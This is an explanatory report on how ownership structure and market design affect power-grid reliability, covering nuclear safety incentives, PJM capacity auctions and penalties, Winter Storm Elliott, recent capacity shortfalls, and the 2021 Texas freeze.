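The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, had the same authority to inspect reactors and order them to close whether or not they had been sold. If the NRC shut the reactor in the example for a year after discovering the neglected cooling system, the owner would lose about $460 million. Even a 3% chance of that loss would make the repair worthwhile. The same closure would cost an integrated utility far less, so the threat of closure is stronger against a merchant owner.

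Hausman thinks the improvement in safety depended heavily on the threat of a regulatory shutdown and might not hold under a weaker regulator. The threat was credible when the sales began. The long shutdowns of 1996 to 1998 came after NRC inspectors, under a new chair, had found dozens of problems at several reactors.

The NRC's strictness varied over the period. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how enforcement grew after the partial meltdown of a Pennsylvania reactor in 1979, and how the Republican Congress of the 1990s then attacked it. Changes in enforcement could bias the comparison between sold and unsold reactors if they differed by region, because most sold reactors were in the Northeast and Midwest and two-thirds of the unsold ones were in the South. Changes that affected all reactors equally would not bias it.

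Evidence from before the sales also suggests that regulatory scrutiny matters for safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer operating license reviews went on to have fewer reportable safety events. Longer reviews may have led to better plants, but the delayed reactors could also have benefited from lessons learned elsewhere while they waited.

### The industry's own inspectors

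The 1979 accident also led the industry to inspect itself. Companies that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, because an accident at one reactor could turn the public against all of them. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) describes how INPO teams visit each plant and assess its staff, equipment, procedures and management. By 2010 they had carried out more than 1,200 reviews. At an annual meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives how every company ranked.

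The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) once sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, but the companies disliked the exposure and the report writers softened their criticism. INPO now sends each report only to the plant's owner, which makes the reports more candid but prevents the public from checking them. INPO has no legal power to close a reactor, and its board consists of chief executives from the companies it inspects.

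Pressure from INPO can still be forceful. At Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant then owned by an integrated utility, Philadelphia Electric, INPO found that managers were not enforcing standards, even though the utility was guaranteed recovery of its costs. The problems were still serious a year later. INPO's president wrote a stern letter and met the company's leaders, and when that failed, INPO formed an industry panel that harshly criticized them. The company's board pushed its top managers into early retirement, and their successors made the needed changes.

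Taylor and Wolak credit INPO with much of the improvement in American nuclear safety since 1979, which began well before the sales. They warned, however, that restructuring had created a new danger as reactors aged, because an owner with doubts about a component would be tempted to keep the reactor running until high prices fell. They put the cost of running a reactor at about $15 per megawatt-hour and the usual market price at $50 to $60, but the price in Texas reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor makes about $30 million in ten hours, roughly what it makes in an ordinary month.

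Long-term contracts discourage owners from withholding power, but they would not remove the temptation to run a reactor past its safe limits, because an owner that had already sold its output would have to buy replacement power at $3,000 if it shut the reactor. A utility under cost-of-service regulation earns no windfall from high prices, and Taylor and Wolak thought it unlikely to push a plant past its safe limits.

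They suggested that safety regulation might have to change, but did not say that INPO was weakening. Competition could weaken it if companies became less willing to share what they learned. But owners would still have reason to share, because an accident anywhere would threaten all of them and an owner loses little when a rival's reactor runs well.

The incentive to maintain a reactor also depends on how long it will stay open. Hausman warned that the results may not apply to a plant about to close. If the reactor in the example had only three months left, a breakdown could cost its owner at most about $116 million in lost profit. Replacing the worn pump would then save an expected $12 million or so, slightly less than the cost of the ten-day shutdown, so the owner would leave the pump alone.

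## PJM pays for capacity: the 2014 polar vortex, Winter Storm Elliott and the shortfalls of 2025–2026

The owner of a gas turbine that runs 25 hours a year has much less reason than a reactor's owner to keep it in repair, and may not earn enough in those hours to justify building it. PJM pays plants to be available so that companies will build such turbines and keep them ready. Even so, about a quarter of its plants were unavailable in each of two freezes since 2014, and in its last two main capacity auctions it bought less than it says it needs.

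### Missing money

Suppose a new turbine runs 25 hours a year, spends $100 on fuel per megawatt-hour, and must earn $132,000 a year per megawatt above its fuel cost to cover its fixed costs and repay its investors. If regulators cap the power price at $1,000 per megawatt-hour, the turbine earns at most $900 × 25 = $22,500. Economists call the $109,500 shortfall the missing money. To break even on power sales alone, the turbine would need a price of $5,380 in all 25 hours. Regulators hesitate to allow that, partly because high prices when supply is tight reward owners who withhold power, as in California.

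An integrated utility could put the turbine in its rate base and charge customers for it. A capacity market replaces that guarantee with a yearly auction. PJM normally holds its main one, the base residual auction, more than three years before the delivery year, which runs from June to May:

1. PJM forecasts peak demand and calculates how much capacity would limit expected shortages to one day in ten years.
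2. It sets a demand curve, which pays a high price when capacity is short and a low one when there is a surplus.
3. Owners offer capacity, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until they meet the curve. Unless lines into an area are full, every accepted plant gets the same price.
4. Retail suppliers pay the bill.

The curve is based on the net cost of new entry, or Net CONE. FERC (2020) defines it as the cost of building a new gas turbine minus the turbine's expected earnings from selling power and reserves. In the example, Net CONE is $109,500 per megawatt-year, or $300 per megawatt-day. A utility can stay out of the auction by showing PJM that it has enough capacity for its own customers, an option called the Fixed Resource Requirement.

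### January 2014

Extreme cold, popularly called the polar vortex, reached PJM on 7 January 2014. At seven that evening, 40,200 of PJM's 183,000 megawatts of generating capacity were unexpectedly out of service, according to its *Cold Weather Resource Performance Improvement Education* (2014). That is 22%, compared with a historical average of 7%. Outage rates exceeded the severe-cold estimates in PJM's operating manual by more than 200%, according to its *Cold Weather Resource Performance Improvement Problem Statement* (2014).

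Interruptions to the gas supply accounted for 23% of the lost capacity. Breakdowns at gas plants made up another 24% and coal plants 34%. PJM also compared plants that could switch to a second fuel, usually oil, with those that could not. At eight that morning, when outages were higher still, the shares out of service were:

| Type of plant | Two fuels | One fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gas turbines | 24% | 57% |
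| Combined-cycle plants | 28% | 29% |
| Steam plants, including coal | 35% | 19% |
| All three types | 29% | 28% |

Simple turbines, which run the least and matter most at the peak, failed less than half as often if they had a second fuel. Across all plants, a second fuel seems to have made no difference, because the steam plants with two fuels did badly. Lack of fuel was still a leading cause of failure among plants with two fuels, so some owners had apparently not kept the second one ready.

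Under the rules at the time, a plant owner could earn substantial capacity revenue and lose little of it if the plant failed when PJM needed it. FERC agreed, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

### A penalty based on the cost of a new plant

PJM proposed stricter rules, called Capacity Performance, and FERC conditionally approved them in its *Order on Proposed Tariff Revisions* (2015). A plant that delivers less than its share during a declared emergency pays for each megawatt-hour it misses, and PJM gives the money to plants that deliver more than theirs. The proposal allowed almost no excuses for failure, according to JD Supra's *PJM Proposes Capacity Performance Rules*. The rate is

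penalty per megawatt-hour = Net CONE per megawatt-day × 365 / 30

The 30 is the number of emergency hours PJM assumed in a year. With Net CONE at $300, the rate is 300 × 365 / 30 = $3,650. A plant that misses all 30 hours pays $109,500 per megawatt, a full year of Net CONE. PJM proposed to cap a year's penalties at 1.5 times that amount, which a plant would reach after missing 45 hours.

The penalty is much weaker if emergencies are rarer than PJM assumed. The table shows what a plant that never runs in an emergency would keep, per megawatt, at two capacity prices.

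| Emergency hours in the year | Penalty | Kept at $50 per megawatt-day | Kept at $300 per megawatt-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10,950 | $7,300 | $98,550 |
| 5 | $18,250 | $0 | $91,250 |
| 30 | $109,500 | −$91,250 | $0 |
| 45 | $164,250 | −$146,000 | −$54,750 |

Norman Bay, FERC's chairman, raised a version of this objection in 2015, calculating that a supplier that never performed could still make money if the auction price was high enough. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2015) thought this unlikely because prices would have to be well above past levels. But even at low prices, a plant that doesn't perform can keep its payments if there are few emergencies.

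New Jersey's utility regulator also challenged the number of hours in the formula. Dividing by 10 instead of 30 would raise the rate to $10,950. FERC accepted 30 but told PJM to report every year on whether the number was realistic, according to the National Law Review (2015). A federal appeals court upheld the new rules in 2017. One argument for caution is that a higher rate makes one bad day more likely to bankrupt an owner, and owners would raise their offers to cover that risk.

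### Winter Storm Elliott

For several years the rules seemed to work. The figures below come from PJM.

| Cold spell | Share of capacity out |
|---|---|
| 7 January 2014 | 22% (24% that morning) |
| 20 February 2015 | 13.4% |
| Winter of 2017–18 | 12% |
| 30–31 January 2019 | 8.6% and 10.6% |
| December 2022 | 24% |

Most of the improvement came by February 2015, four months before FERC approved the penalties. Utility Dive (2015) reported that PJM credited changes it and its members had made after 2014. Delaware Business Now (2018) reported that milder wind chill also explains part of the low rate in the winter of 2017–18. The first main auction under the new rules covered 2018–19, so Elliott was their first severe test.

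Temperatures fell quickly on 23 December 2022, at the start of a holiday weekend, and PJM's demand set a record for December. About 12,000 megawatts of generating capacity was already out that morning, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott FAQ* (2023). On 24 December the total reached almost 46,000 megawatts. Gas plants made up about 70% of the lost capacity and coal plants 16%. PJM called the outages "unprecedented and not anticipated", although 44,700 megawatts had been out on the morning of 7 January 2014, about the same share of a slightly smaller fleet.

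NGSA's *An Analysis of PJM's Winter Storm Elliott Report* (2023) attributes 53% of the gas outages to equipment failure and 34% to trouble getting fuel. NGSA represents gas suppliers, which have an interest in blaming power plants, but its figures come from PJM. Gas wells and pipelines also freeze, which was a larger part of the problem in Texas.

PJM did not have to cut off any customers. It used several emergency procedures and asked the public to use less power, and at times it still helped its neighbors, according to the American Public Power Association. Duke Energy's vertically integrated utilities in the Carolinas did cut off customers on 24 December. Vertical integration therefore did not prevent outages in the storm, though one weekend is little evidence about which structure copes better in general.

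PJM charged about $1.8 billion in penalties to roughly 750 plants and other resources, or 83% of what they had earned from capacity that year, Utility Dive reported. The share was so high because the 2022–23 capacity price was only $50 per megawatt-day, or $18,250 per megawatt for the year. At the rate in the example, missing five hours would use up all of that. Owners contested the charges, and in December 2023 FERC approved a settlement that cut them by almost a third.

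The penalties hadn't led owners to prepare well enough. Before the storm, an owner would have weighed the cost of protecting a plant against a penalty that might come once in several years and might later be reduced in a settlement. Plants performed better in January 2024, when outages peaked at 16,119 megawatts. The larger penalties may have helped, but PJM also credited a steadier gas supply and fewer frozen wells, according to PA Environment Daily (2024).

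### Smaller credits for gas plants

Elliott also showed that PJM had been counting its plants wrongly. Until 2025–26 it credited a plant with its full capacity minus the share it usually lost to breakdowns. Imagine 100 gas plants of 500 megawatts, each with a 5% chance of being out at any time. If they fail independently, the grid loses 2,500 megawatts on average, with a standard deviation of

500 × √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 1,090 megawatts

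so it would almost never lose more than 6,000. But if a freeze stops 30% of them at once, it loses 15,000. Three days like that in a year would raise each plant's average outage rate only from 5% to about 5.2%, so the old credit would hardly change.

In its report on the storm, PJM recommended crediting gas plants with 63 to 76% of their capacity in winter instead of 95%, according to PA Environment Daily (2023). A 500-megawatt plant would then count as 315 to 380 megawatts rather than 475. Since the 2025–26 delivery year, PJM has based credits on how much an extra megawatt of each type of plant adds to reliability, so a type whose plants tend to fail in the same freeze gets much less credit. PJM applies the lower credit before a freeze, whereas it charges the penalty afterward, when an owner may be unable to pay.

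### From $28.92 to the price cap

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results of past auctions. Reserves are shown as a share of forecast peak demand.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Reserve target | Reserves bought | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | $140.00 | 14.7% | 21.5% | $9.3 billion |
| 2022–23 | $50.00 | 14.9% | 19.9% | $3.9 billion |
| 2023–24 | $34.13 | 14.9% | 20.3% | $2.2 billion |
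| 2024–25 | $28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% | $2.2 billion |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% | $14.7 billion |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | 18.6% | 18.9% | $16.1 billion |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | 20.0% | 14.9% | $16.4 billion |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | 20.0% | 14.7% | $16.4 billion |

The price rose ninefold in 2025–26 even though PJM was still buying more than its target. The surplus had shrunk from 2.7 percentage points to 0.7, and a steep demand curve turns a small change in the surplus into a large change in price. The new credits took effect in the same auction. Owners offered 17,000 megawatts more installed capacity than the year before, largely because the area served by Dominion, an integrated utility in Virginia, had rejoined the auction, but the credited amount fell by 13,000 megawatts. PJM also measured its requirement in credited megawatts, so the new credits alone don't explain the price increase.

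A household that uses 2 kilowatts at the peak, and whose supplier buys all its capacity at the auction price, would pay about $21 a year for capacity at $28.92 per megawatt-day and $237 at $325. Actual bills vary because utilities and state commissions decide how to divide the cost among customers, and many suppliers have contracts or plants of their own.

Governors in PJM's region responded by agreeing with PJM on a cap and a floor for the capacity price. The last three auctions ended at the cap, which varies slightly from year to year. A fourth auction under the cap and floor is due in December 2026.

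In December 2025, PJM's capacity auction left the region as a whole short of its requirement for the first time. PJM (2025) put the gap for 2027–28 at 6,623 megawatts. Later reports give 6,516 because PJM subtracted from the requirement 106.5 megawatts that customers had promised to cut when prices are high. In the July 2026 auction, the gap for 2028–29 was 6,831 megawatts. The auction bought 138,318 megawatts and the utilities outside it supplied 10,864, against a requirement of 156,013.

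PJM says the gap means thinner reserves and more risk, but not necessarily that it will have to cut off customers. The target has also risen. PJM would have 14.7% in reserve in 2028–29, just below its 14.9% target for 2023–24. But that older target gave too little weight to the risk of plants failing together, as many did during Elliott.

In PJM's simulation without the cap, the price was $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago. PJM would have bought only 77 more megawatts, at an extra cost of $13.3 billion, because it had already accepted nearly everything on offer. But PJM notes that owners might have made different offers without the cap, and that a cap can discourage investment in later years.

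Withholding doesn't explain much of the gap either. Owners failed to offer 193 megawatts of credited capacity that the rules required them to offer, less than 3% of the shortfall.

The more worrying number is the 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades, down from 774 in the previous auction. PJM's credited supply rose by about 3,700 megawatts, mostly because PJM raised the credits of existing plants. Demand is growing much faster. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion in costs from the last four auctions to data centers.

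### The backstop purchase

On 16 January 2026 the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states signed a statement of seven principles. The signers asked PJM to hold a special auction by September, offer new plants 15 years of guaranteed revenue and charge data centers for the cost. PJM's existing rules required a backstop auction only after three main auctions in a row had fallen well short, and only one had so far.

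PJM missed the deadline. According to mestes (2026), a lawyer who writes a newsletter about the grid, PJM's board opened formal talks with its members in April, and the members voted on 13 proposals on 30 June. Only one passed, and the board thought it would not bring in enough capacity because it was voluntary. The board chose its own plan, which PJM filed with FERC on 31 July. FERC has 60 days to rule, which gave it until the end of September.

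FERC accepted most of the plan on 29 September but suspended it, mainly over who would pay. A 2017 court decision prevents FERC from approving a filing on condition that the applicant rewrite important parts of it, so FERC suggested changes and invited PJM to file again. mestes argues that the changes were small enough for FERC to have ordered them. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

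PJM filed its amended plan on 29 October. According to PJM (2026), the grid operator would take offers from 1 to 28 March 2027 and announce the results on 10 May. It would sign commitments of up to 15 years and pay an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, about the price its simulation produced for an auction without a cap. Retail suppliers would pay according to how much demand from large users grows in their area between the summer of 2026 and 2028–29, and would still owe the money if they left PJM.

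Nobody yet knows how much PJM will buy. Judging by the July shortfall, the figure would be about 6,800 megawatts. But *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that utilities have since cut their forecasts of demand from large users, and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the figure could be as low as 630. At the $555 ceiling, 6,800 megawatts would cost $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years, while 630 megawatts would cost $1.9 billion over the same period.

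The gap between those estimates is about 4% of PJM's forecast peak demand, so a modest error in the forecast can create or remove almost the whole shortage. Speculative projects inflate forecasts, but the amended plan also gives utilities a reason to report too little growth, because reporting less lowers the bill for their area. There is no evidence that this is why the forecasts fell. In August PJM still thought data center demand could grow by 70,000 megawatts by 2038.

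### A failure of competition or of design

Critics of competition can point to four auctions with high prices that have attracted very little new supply, and to the low prices in the years before them. Over the eight auctions in the table, the price averaged $189 per megawatt-day, so the turbine in the example, which needs $300, would have lost money even with the recent high prices. Each auction also sets the price for only one year, while a plant takes decades to pay for itself.

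Existing owners also have a reason not to end a shortage. If a company with 20,000 megawatts built enough new plants to lower the price by $100 per megawatt-day, it would lose $730 million a year on the plants it already had. A newcomer would have no existing plants to lose money on, but it would first have to get through PJM's backlog of connection requests. An integrated utility serving its own customers would not have this motive and might be tempted to build too much.

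The other reading is that the fault lies in PJM's rules rather than in competition. Greene and Willey (2026), who work with the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argue in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem* that the market came to depend too heavily on spot prices. Snitchler (2026), in *The PJM market is working*, also wants to strengthen competition rather than abandon it, though he speaks for companies that own more than 225,000 megawatts of power plants and profit from high prices.

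The auction calendar supports the design argument. PJM held its auction for 2027–28 about 18 months before the delivery year and its auction for 2028–29 about 23 months before, rather than more than three years ahead. That is too late for most companies to plan and build a gas plant in response to the price. But PJM blames "an unprecedented surge in data center load" and global supply chain problems, and an integrated utility would also have to wait for turbines and permits.

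PJM's simulations allow a rough comparison of the two structures, because the region contains both. When PJM reran the 2027–28 auction without a price cap, only Dominion's area, where the utility still owns power plants, had a higher price than the rest. In the 2028–29 simulation, it was the area around Chicago, where the utility gave up its plants. Local shortages have therefore appeared under both structures. Dominion's area also has unusually many data centers, so this isn't a clean test.

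The design argument seems stronger for the size of the shortage, because any system that needs years to build a plant would have struggled to keep up with demand that utilities keep re-estimating. The critics are right that restructured states left almost nobody with both a duty and a reason to commit to a plant for decades. California's utilities lacked long-term contracts because the rules forbade them, while PJM's suppliers could sign them but had little reason to when capacity cost $28.92. The backstop purchase would provide such contracts without reuniting the companies.

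### Utilities that want plants again

Some utilities and state politicians would rather go back to utility ownership of power plants. Besides the requests from utilities in New York and several PJM states, Maryland lawmakers considered a bill to let Exelon, the parent of the Baltimore utility BGE, build plants. Emily Scarr of the consumer group Maryland PIRG objected that customers would pay if the company overspent or a plant became useless, according to WMAR. BGE replied that the state badly needs more generation, and that this could lower capacity prices.

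Customers already bear some of these risks under the backstop plan. The table compares the options.

| | Plant paid through yearly auctions | Plant with a backstop commitment | Plant in a utility's rate base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction costs too much | Owner pays | Owner pays, if the price is fixed | Customers pay, unless the regulator finds the spending imprudent |
| Demand is lower than forecast | Owner earns less | Suppliers and their customers keep paying for up to 15 years | Customers keep paying for the life of the plant |

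If a utility planned a $1 billion plant and spent $1.3 billion, a 10% return on the overrun would add $30 million to customers' bills in the first year, before depreciation. If the plant had a fixed-price commitment, the same overrun would come out of the owner's profit. The backstop commitment therefore looks better for most plants, provided companies offer enough commitments at a price PJM will pay. If they don't, utility ownership makes more sense as a last resort.

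BGE's claim about capacity prices also depends on what it builds. It said the Maryland bill would focus on community solar, which helps on summer afternoons but produces nothing at 7 p.m. in January. PJM was missing 40,200 megawatts of generation at that hour during the January 2014 polar vortex.

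## The Texas freeze of February 2021: what failed, and why it had not been protected

PJM pays power plants in advance for being available. The main Texas grid pays them only for the power and operating reserves they supply, so a plant can earn a great deal by running through a freeze but earns nothing if it fails. In February 2021 the price of power in Texas reached $9,000 per megawatt-hour, yet so many plants failed that the grid operator, ERCOT, had to keep customers disconnected for almost three days.

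### A market without capacity payments

*Profitability and investment risk of Texan power system winterization* (Gruber, Gauster and colleagues, 2021) describes how an energy-only market pays for plants that rarely run. When spare capacity fell below 8,000 megawatts, a formula raised the price above what owners were asking. Below 2,000 megawatts, it set the price at the cap, then $9,000. The turbine in the PJM example, running 25 hours a year, needed a price of $5,380 to cover its costs. At the Texas cap, it could cover them in 15 hours.

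After the freeze, some critics blamed the lack of a capacity market with penalties for plants that fail. Lo Prete and Blumsack (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability of bulk power systems*, doubt that one would have given owners a stronger incentive, because the penalties in other American markets were lower than the Texas price cap. PJM's penalty, for example, was $3,650 per megawatt-hour. A Texas owner whose plant failed lost sales at the $9,000 cap, or had to buy power at that price if it had already sold its output. PJM also lost 24% of its capacity in Winter Storm Elliott, when its penalties were in force.

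The formula did not raise prices enough on its own. On 15 February, offers were setting prices at around $1,200 while ERCOT was already cutting off customers, so the state's Public Utility Commission ordered the price raised toward the cap.

### Nine minutes from collapse

ERCOT serves 90% of Texas's electricity demand. Its grid runs separately from the rest of the country's and can import only slightly more than 1,000 megawatts. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reconstructs the event hour by hour.

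ERCOT warned plant and line owners on 8 February to prepare for severe cold. Over the next six days ice stopped many wind turbines and gas became harder to get, but enough plants kept running to meet demand. On the evening of 14 February demand reached 69,871 megawatts, a winter record, partly because more than 60% of Texas homes use electric heating. Temperatures fell to 6°F in Austin and 10°F in Houston.

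Around midnight, plants began failing much faster. When plants produce less than customers use, the frequency of the grid's alternating current drops. If it drops too far, plants disconnect to avoid damage, which lowers the frequency further. ERCOT ordered local utilities to cut 1,000 megawatts of demand at 1:20 a.m. and soon ordered another 1,000, but more plants failed. At one point ERCOT's operators had nine minutes to raise the frequency before about 17,000 megawatts of plants would have disconnected. The frequency stayed below the danger level for more than four minutes before recovering. *The ERCOT Market's Cap and the Power Grid's Long Winter's Nap* reports that, according to experts, a complete collapse would have caused outages lasting months.

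ERCOT's power cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts on the evening of 15 February. From 7 a.m. that day until 1 p.m. on 17 February, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable, nearly half of the record winter demand. Utilities normally rotate blackouts so that nobody goes without power for long, but many had trouble rotating cuts this large, and some customers had no power for four days. Counts of the people affected range from 4.5 million to more than 11 million, probably because some sources count customers rather than people, and one customer is often a whole household.

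Estimates of the death toll also vary. *Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, by the economists Golding, Kumar and Mertens of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, gave an early figure of at least 111. FERC and NERC later reported at least 210, based on a count from July 2021. Most of the deaths were connected to the power outages, and the causes included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and illnesses made worse by the cold. Both figures are minimums, since a doctor may record a death from heart failure in a cold house without mentioning the storm.

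### Frozen instruments and missing gas

FERC and NERC counted 1,045 generating units that failed, lost output or could not start between 8 and 20 February. The count covers Texas and the neighboring parts of the south-central United States. Gas plants made up 58% of these units, wind farms 27% and coal plants 6%. Many units failed more than once, for a total of 4,124 incidents:

| Cause | Share of incidents |
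|---|---|
| Frozen equipment | 44.2% |
| Fuel problems, mostly a lack of gas | 31.4% |
| Mechanical or electrical faults | 21% |

The mechanical and electrical faults became more common as temperatures fell, so the cold probably caused some of those too.

Much of the frozen equipment was small. A power plant measures steam and water pressure through thin tubes called sensing lines. If the water in a tube freezes, the control system gets a false reading and may shut the plant down. Frozen instruments of this kind accounted for 34.5% of the freeze-related losses in ERCOT, and ice on wind turbine blades for 32%. FERC (2021) concluded that protecting four types of component could have reduced freeze-related outages in ERCOT by 67%, assuming the protection worked everywhere.

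Owners also had a poor idea of what their plants could withstand. In 81% of the freeze-related outages, the temperature was above the unit's stated design minimum. If a plant is rated to run at 5°F but fails at 15°F, neither its owner nor the grid operator can tell from the rating that it is vulnerable at 15°F.

Gas-fired power plants depend on wells, processing plants and pipelines, which froze too. On 17 February, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was less than half its January average, while households were burning more gas for heating. Many power plants had bought gas or pipeline space on terms that cost less in ordinary weather but let the supplier interrupt deliveries.

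The electricity and gas shortages then made each other worse. Gas wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors often run on electricity. Utilities keep lists of critical customers whom they try not to cut off, but most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were neither on such a list nor otherwise protected. Some lost power in the blackouts, which left less gas for power plants and led to more blackouts.

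Golding and colleagues call this a "death spiral" and think that it disrupted gas supplies more than freezing did. FERC and NERC's figures suggest it played a smaller role. Freezing and shutdowns to prevent freezing caused 43.3% of the fall in gas production, while loss of power, including from lines brought down by the weather, caused 21.5%. Power loss's share was already 18% on 14 February, when the blackouts had barely begun, so downed lines probably explain much of it.

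A lack of gas caused 27.3% of the incidents at power plants across the region. If power cuts were responsible for about a fifth of those, they caused roughly 6% of the total. The share may have been higher in Texas, where the blackouts lasted longest. Putting gas sites on the critical list would have helped at very little cost, but most of the shortage would have remained.

The split between gas supply and electricity generation is much older than restructuring. Integrated utilities also bought gas from other companies, so reuniting plants and wires would not have put the gas wells under the same owner. But an integrated utility could have bought uninterruptible gas and passed the cost on to its customers, while a merchant owner would have had to pay for it out of its own profits.

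### Neighbors with integrated utilities

The same cold front hit two neighboring regions, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) and the southern part of MISO, where integrated utilities still owned most plants. Both cut off far fewer customers than Texas did.

| | ERCOT | SPP | MISO South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average capacity unavailable | 34,000 MW for just over two days | 20,000 MW for four days | 14,500 MW for two days |
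| As a share of installed capacity other than wind and solar | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Units with no winterization plan | 7% | 15% | 4% |
| Largest cut for lack of power | 20,000 MW | 2,718 MW | 700 MW |
| Total duration of those cuts | Nearly three days | Just over four hours | Just over two hours |

The shares in the second row are FERC and NERC's outage figures divided by the size of each fleet. They are slightly too high for ERCOT and SPP, because some of the capacity that was out there was wind. MISO South had no wind farms, so its plants may have done about as badly as those in Texas. SPP's plants did better, but its territory extends to North Dakota, where plants have to cope with hard winters every year. SPP also had the highest share of units without a winterization plan.

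The difference in blackouts came mostly from imports. The eastern United States was not as cold, and nearly 13,000 megawatts flowed from there into MISO on 15 February, some of which went on to SPP. SPP's cuts peaked when MISO had to reduce SPP's share because MISO's own lines were overloaded. MISO separately cut about 2,000 megawatts of demand to protect those lines.

ERCOT cut off about 14,000 megawatts of demand on average. If it could have imported 13,000 megawatts instead of 1,000, it might have avoided most of the blackouts. That estimate is an upper limit because MISO and SPP were already using the power, so new lines to those two grids alone would have brought Texas much less. FERC and NERC recommended studying additional connections between ERCOT and other grids.

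The neighbors may also have coped better because their cold was milder. In that case, the integrated utilities look worse, since they lost almost as large a share of their plants in easier conditions. Either way, the comparison gives little reason to think that integrated utilities protected their plants better. It is strong evidence that being connected to a region with different weather helps.

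Some Texas customers, including those in El Paso, still had integrated utilities. But El Paso is on the western grid rather than ERCOT, so its utility could draw power from neighboring utilities that the rest of the state could not reach. Comparing El Paso with the rest of Texas therefore can't separate the effect of integration from the effect of being connected to the western grid.

Inside ERCOT, some cities, including Austin and San Antonio, own utilities that have both power plants and wires. When power runs short, ERCOT orders local utilities to cut demand whether or not their own plants are running. A city that had protected its plants would have saved a great deal of money but could not have kept its residents out of the blackouts. Denton, a city north of Dallas, also owns its utility, but it still lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

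### Ten years of advice

Texas had a smaller version of the same failure in February 2011, when a freeze disabled thousands of megawatts of power plants in the Southwest and ERCOT ordered rolling blackouts. Federal investigators published detailed advice on protecting equipment, and regional reliability bodies repeated it at yearly workshops. After another freeze in 2018, investigators again found frozen sensing lines, valves and water pipes. In 2021 the unplanned outages were more than four times as large as in 2011.

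Texas passed no law after 2011 requiring power plants to winterize, and the federal standards did not require any particular protection, so owners were free to ignore the 2011 report's advice. According to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021), power producers had not protected their plants as the report advised. Hirs (2022), in *A Decade of Deliberate Inaction*, blames the generating companies for failing to invest.

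The weather in February 2021 was not unprecedented, although conditions went far beyond what the market and the grid were designed for, as Knowledge Problem's *The State Senate is Messing with Texas* argues. FERC and NERC found that 1983 was colder than 2021 on several days in Dallas and Houston, and that 1989 was still Houston's coldest winter on record. These earlier freezes weaken the claim by defenders of the market that nobody could reasonably have prepared for the storm.

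Gruber and colleagues simulated how the grid of 2021 would have fared in the weather of each year since 1950. They found nine severe shortages in 71 years, counting 2021. The 2021 shortage was the largest because the cold lasted so long, but the simulated shortage for 1983 was almost as large. Although the climate had warmed, they found no significant decline in freezes severe enough to matter for the grid. No freeze of similar severity had occurred since 1989, before Texas restructured, so few owners had seen how one could affect their plants or profits.

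Planners were not prepared either. ERCOT's most extreme winter scenario assumed a peak demand of 67,208 megawatts, about 9,600 less than customers would have used without the blackouts. ERCOT had considered very high demand and very low output in separate scenarios, although severe cold causes both. In *Response of Jacob Mays to Commission Staff's Request for Comments*, a filing with the state's utility regulator, Mays (2022) notes that an earlier study had predicted an average of about 2,300 megawatt-hours of unmet demand a year. The freeze left about 1,000,000 megawatt-hours unmet, more than 400 years' worth at that rate. A plant owner who relied on such models would have expected very few hours of high prices in winter.

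### What winterizing costs and earns

Northern power plants are often inside buildings, while many Texas plants are in the open because their main problem is summer heat. Enclosing a gas turbine can make it harder to cool, but most of the recommended protection against cold is insulation, heaters and wind barriers.

The federal report on the 2011 freeze estimated that winterizing a gas plant would cost $50,000 to $500,000. Golding and colleagues adjusted those figures for inflation and put the total for all 162 gas plants in Texas at no more than $95 million. Winterizing new oil and gas wells would cost another $85 million to $200 million a year. Wind turbines are harder to winterize because blades with built-in heaters cost about $400,000 per turbine and must be fitted at the factory. Better coatings and cold-weather lubricants cost less and prevent most of the ice.

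They compared these costs with the value of the electricity that customers lost, which they estimated at $4.3 billion. If such a freeze happens once a decade, spending up to $430 million a year to prevent the blackouts would be worthwhile. This estimate is cautious because it values the power that households lost at 11.76 cents per kilowatt-hour, about what they paid for it. Someone in a freezing house would pay far more. The total cost to the Texas economy was probably $80 billion to $130 billion.

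Gruber and colleagues asked whether owners themselves could have made money from winterizing. They estimated a much higher cost, about $450 million for each 1,000 megawatts of gas plant, because they included secure fuel, either from winterized wells or from gas stored near the plant. Against that, they set the extra sales at $9,000 per megawatt-hour during simulated freezes over 30 years, discounted at 5% a year:

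| | Expected extra revenue per 1,000 MW | Chance of losing money |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 MW of gas plant winterized | $1.06 billion | 16% |
| 10th 1,000 MW | Between $0.52 billion and $1.06 billion | 36.2% |
| 14th 1,000 MW | $0.52 billion | Not given |

Revenue falls as more plants are protected, because fewer hours of shortage remain. Even so, winterizing about 15,000 megawatts of gas plant, slightly more than ERCOT's average cut during the blackouts, would have paid for itself on average. Coal plants and wind farms would have been even cheaper to protect relative to what they could earn.

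A rough check gives a value close to the published figure. The nine simulated shortages lasted 595 hours in total, or about 8.4 hours a year. A 1,000-megawatt plant selling power at $9,000 in those hours would earn $75 million a year on average. Over 30 years, at a 5% discount rate, those earnings are worth about $1.16 billion.

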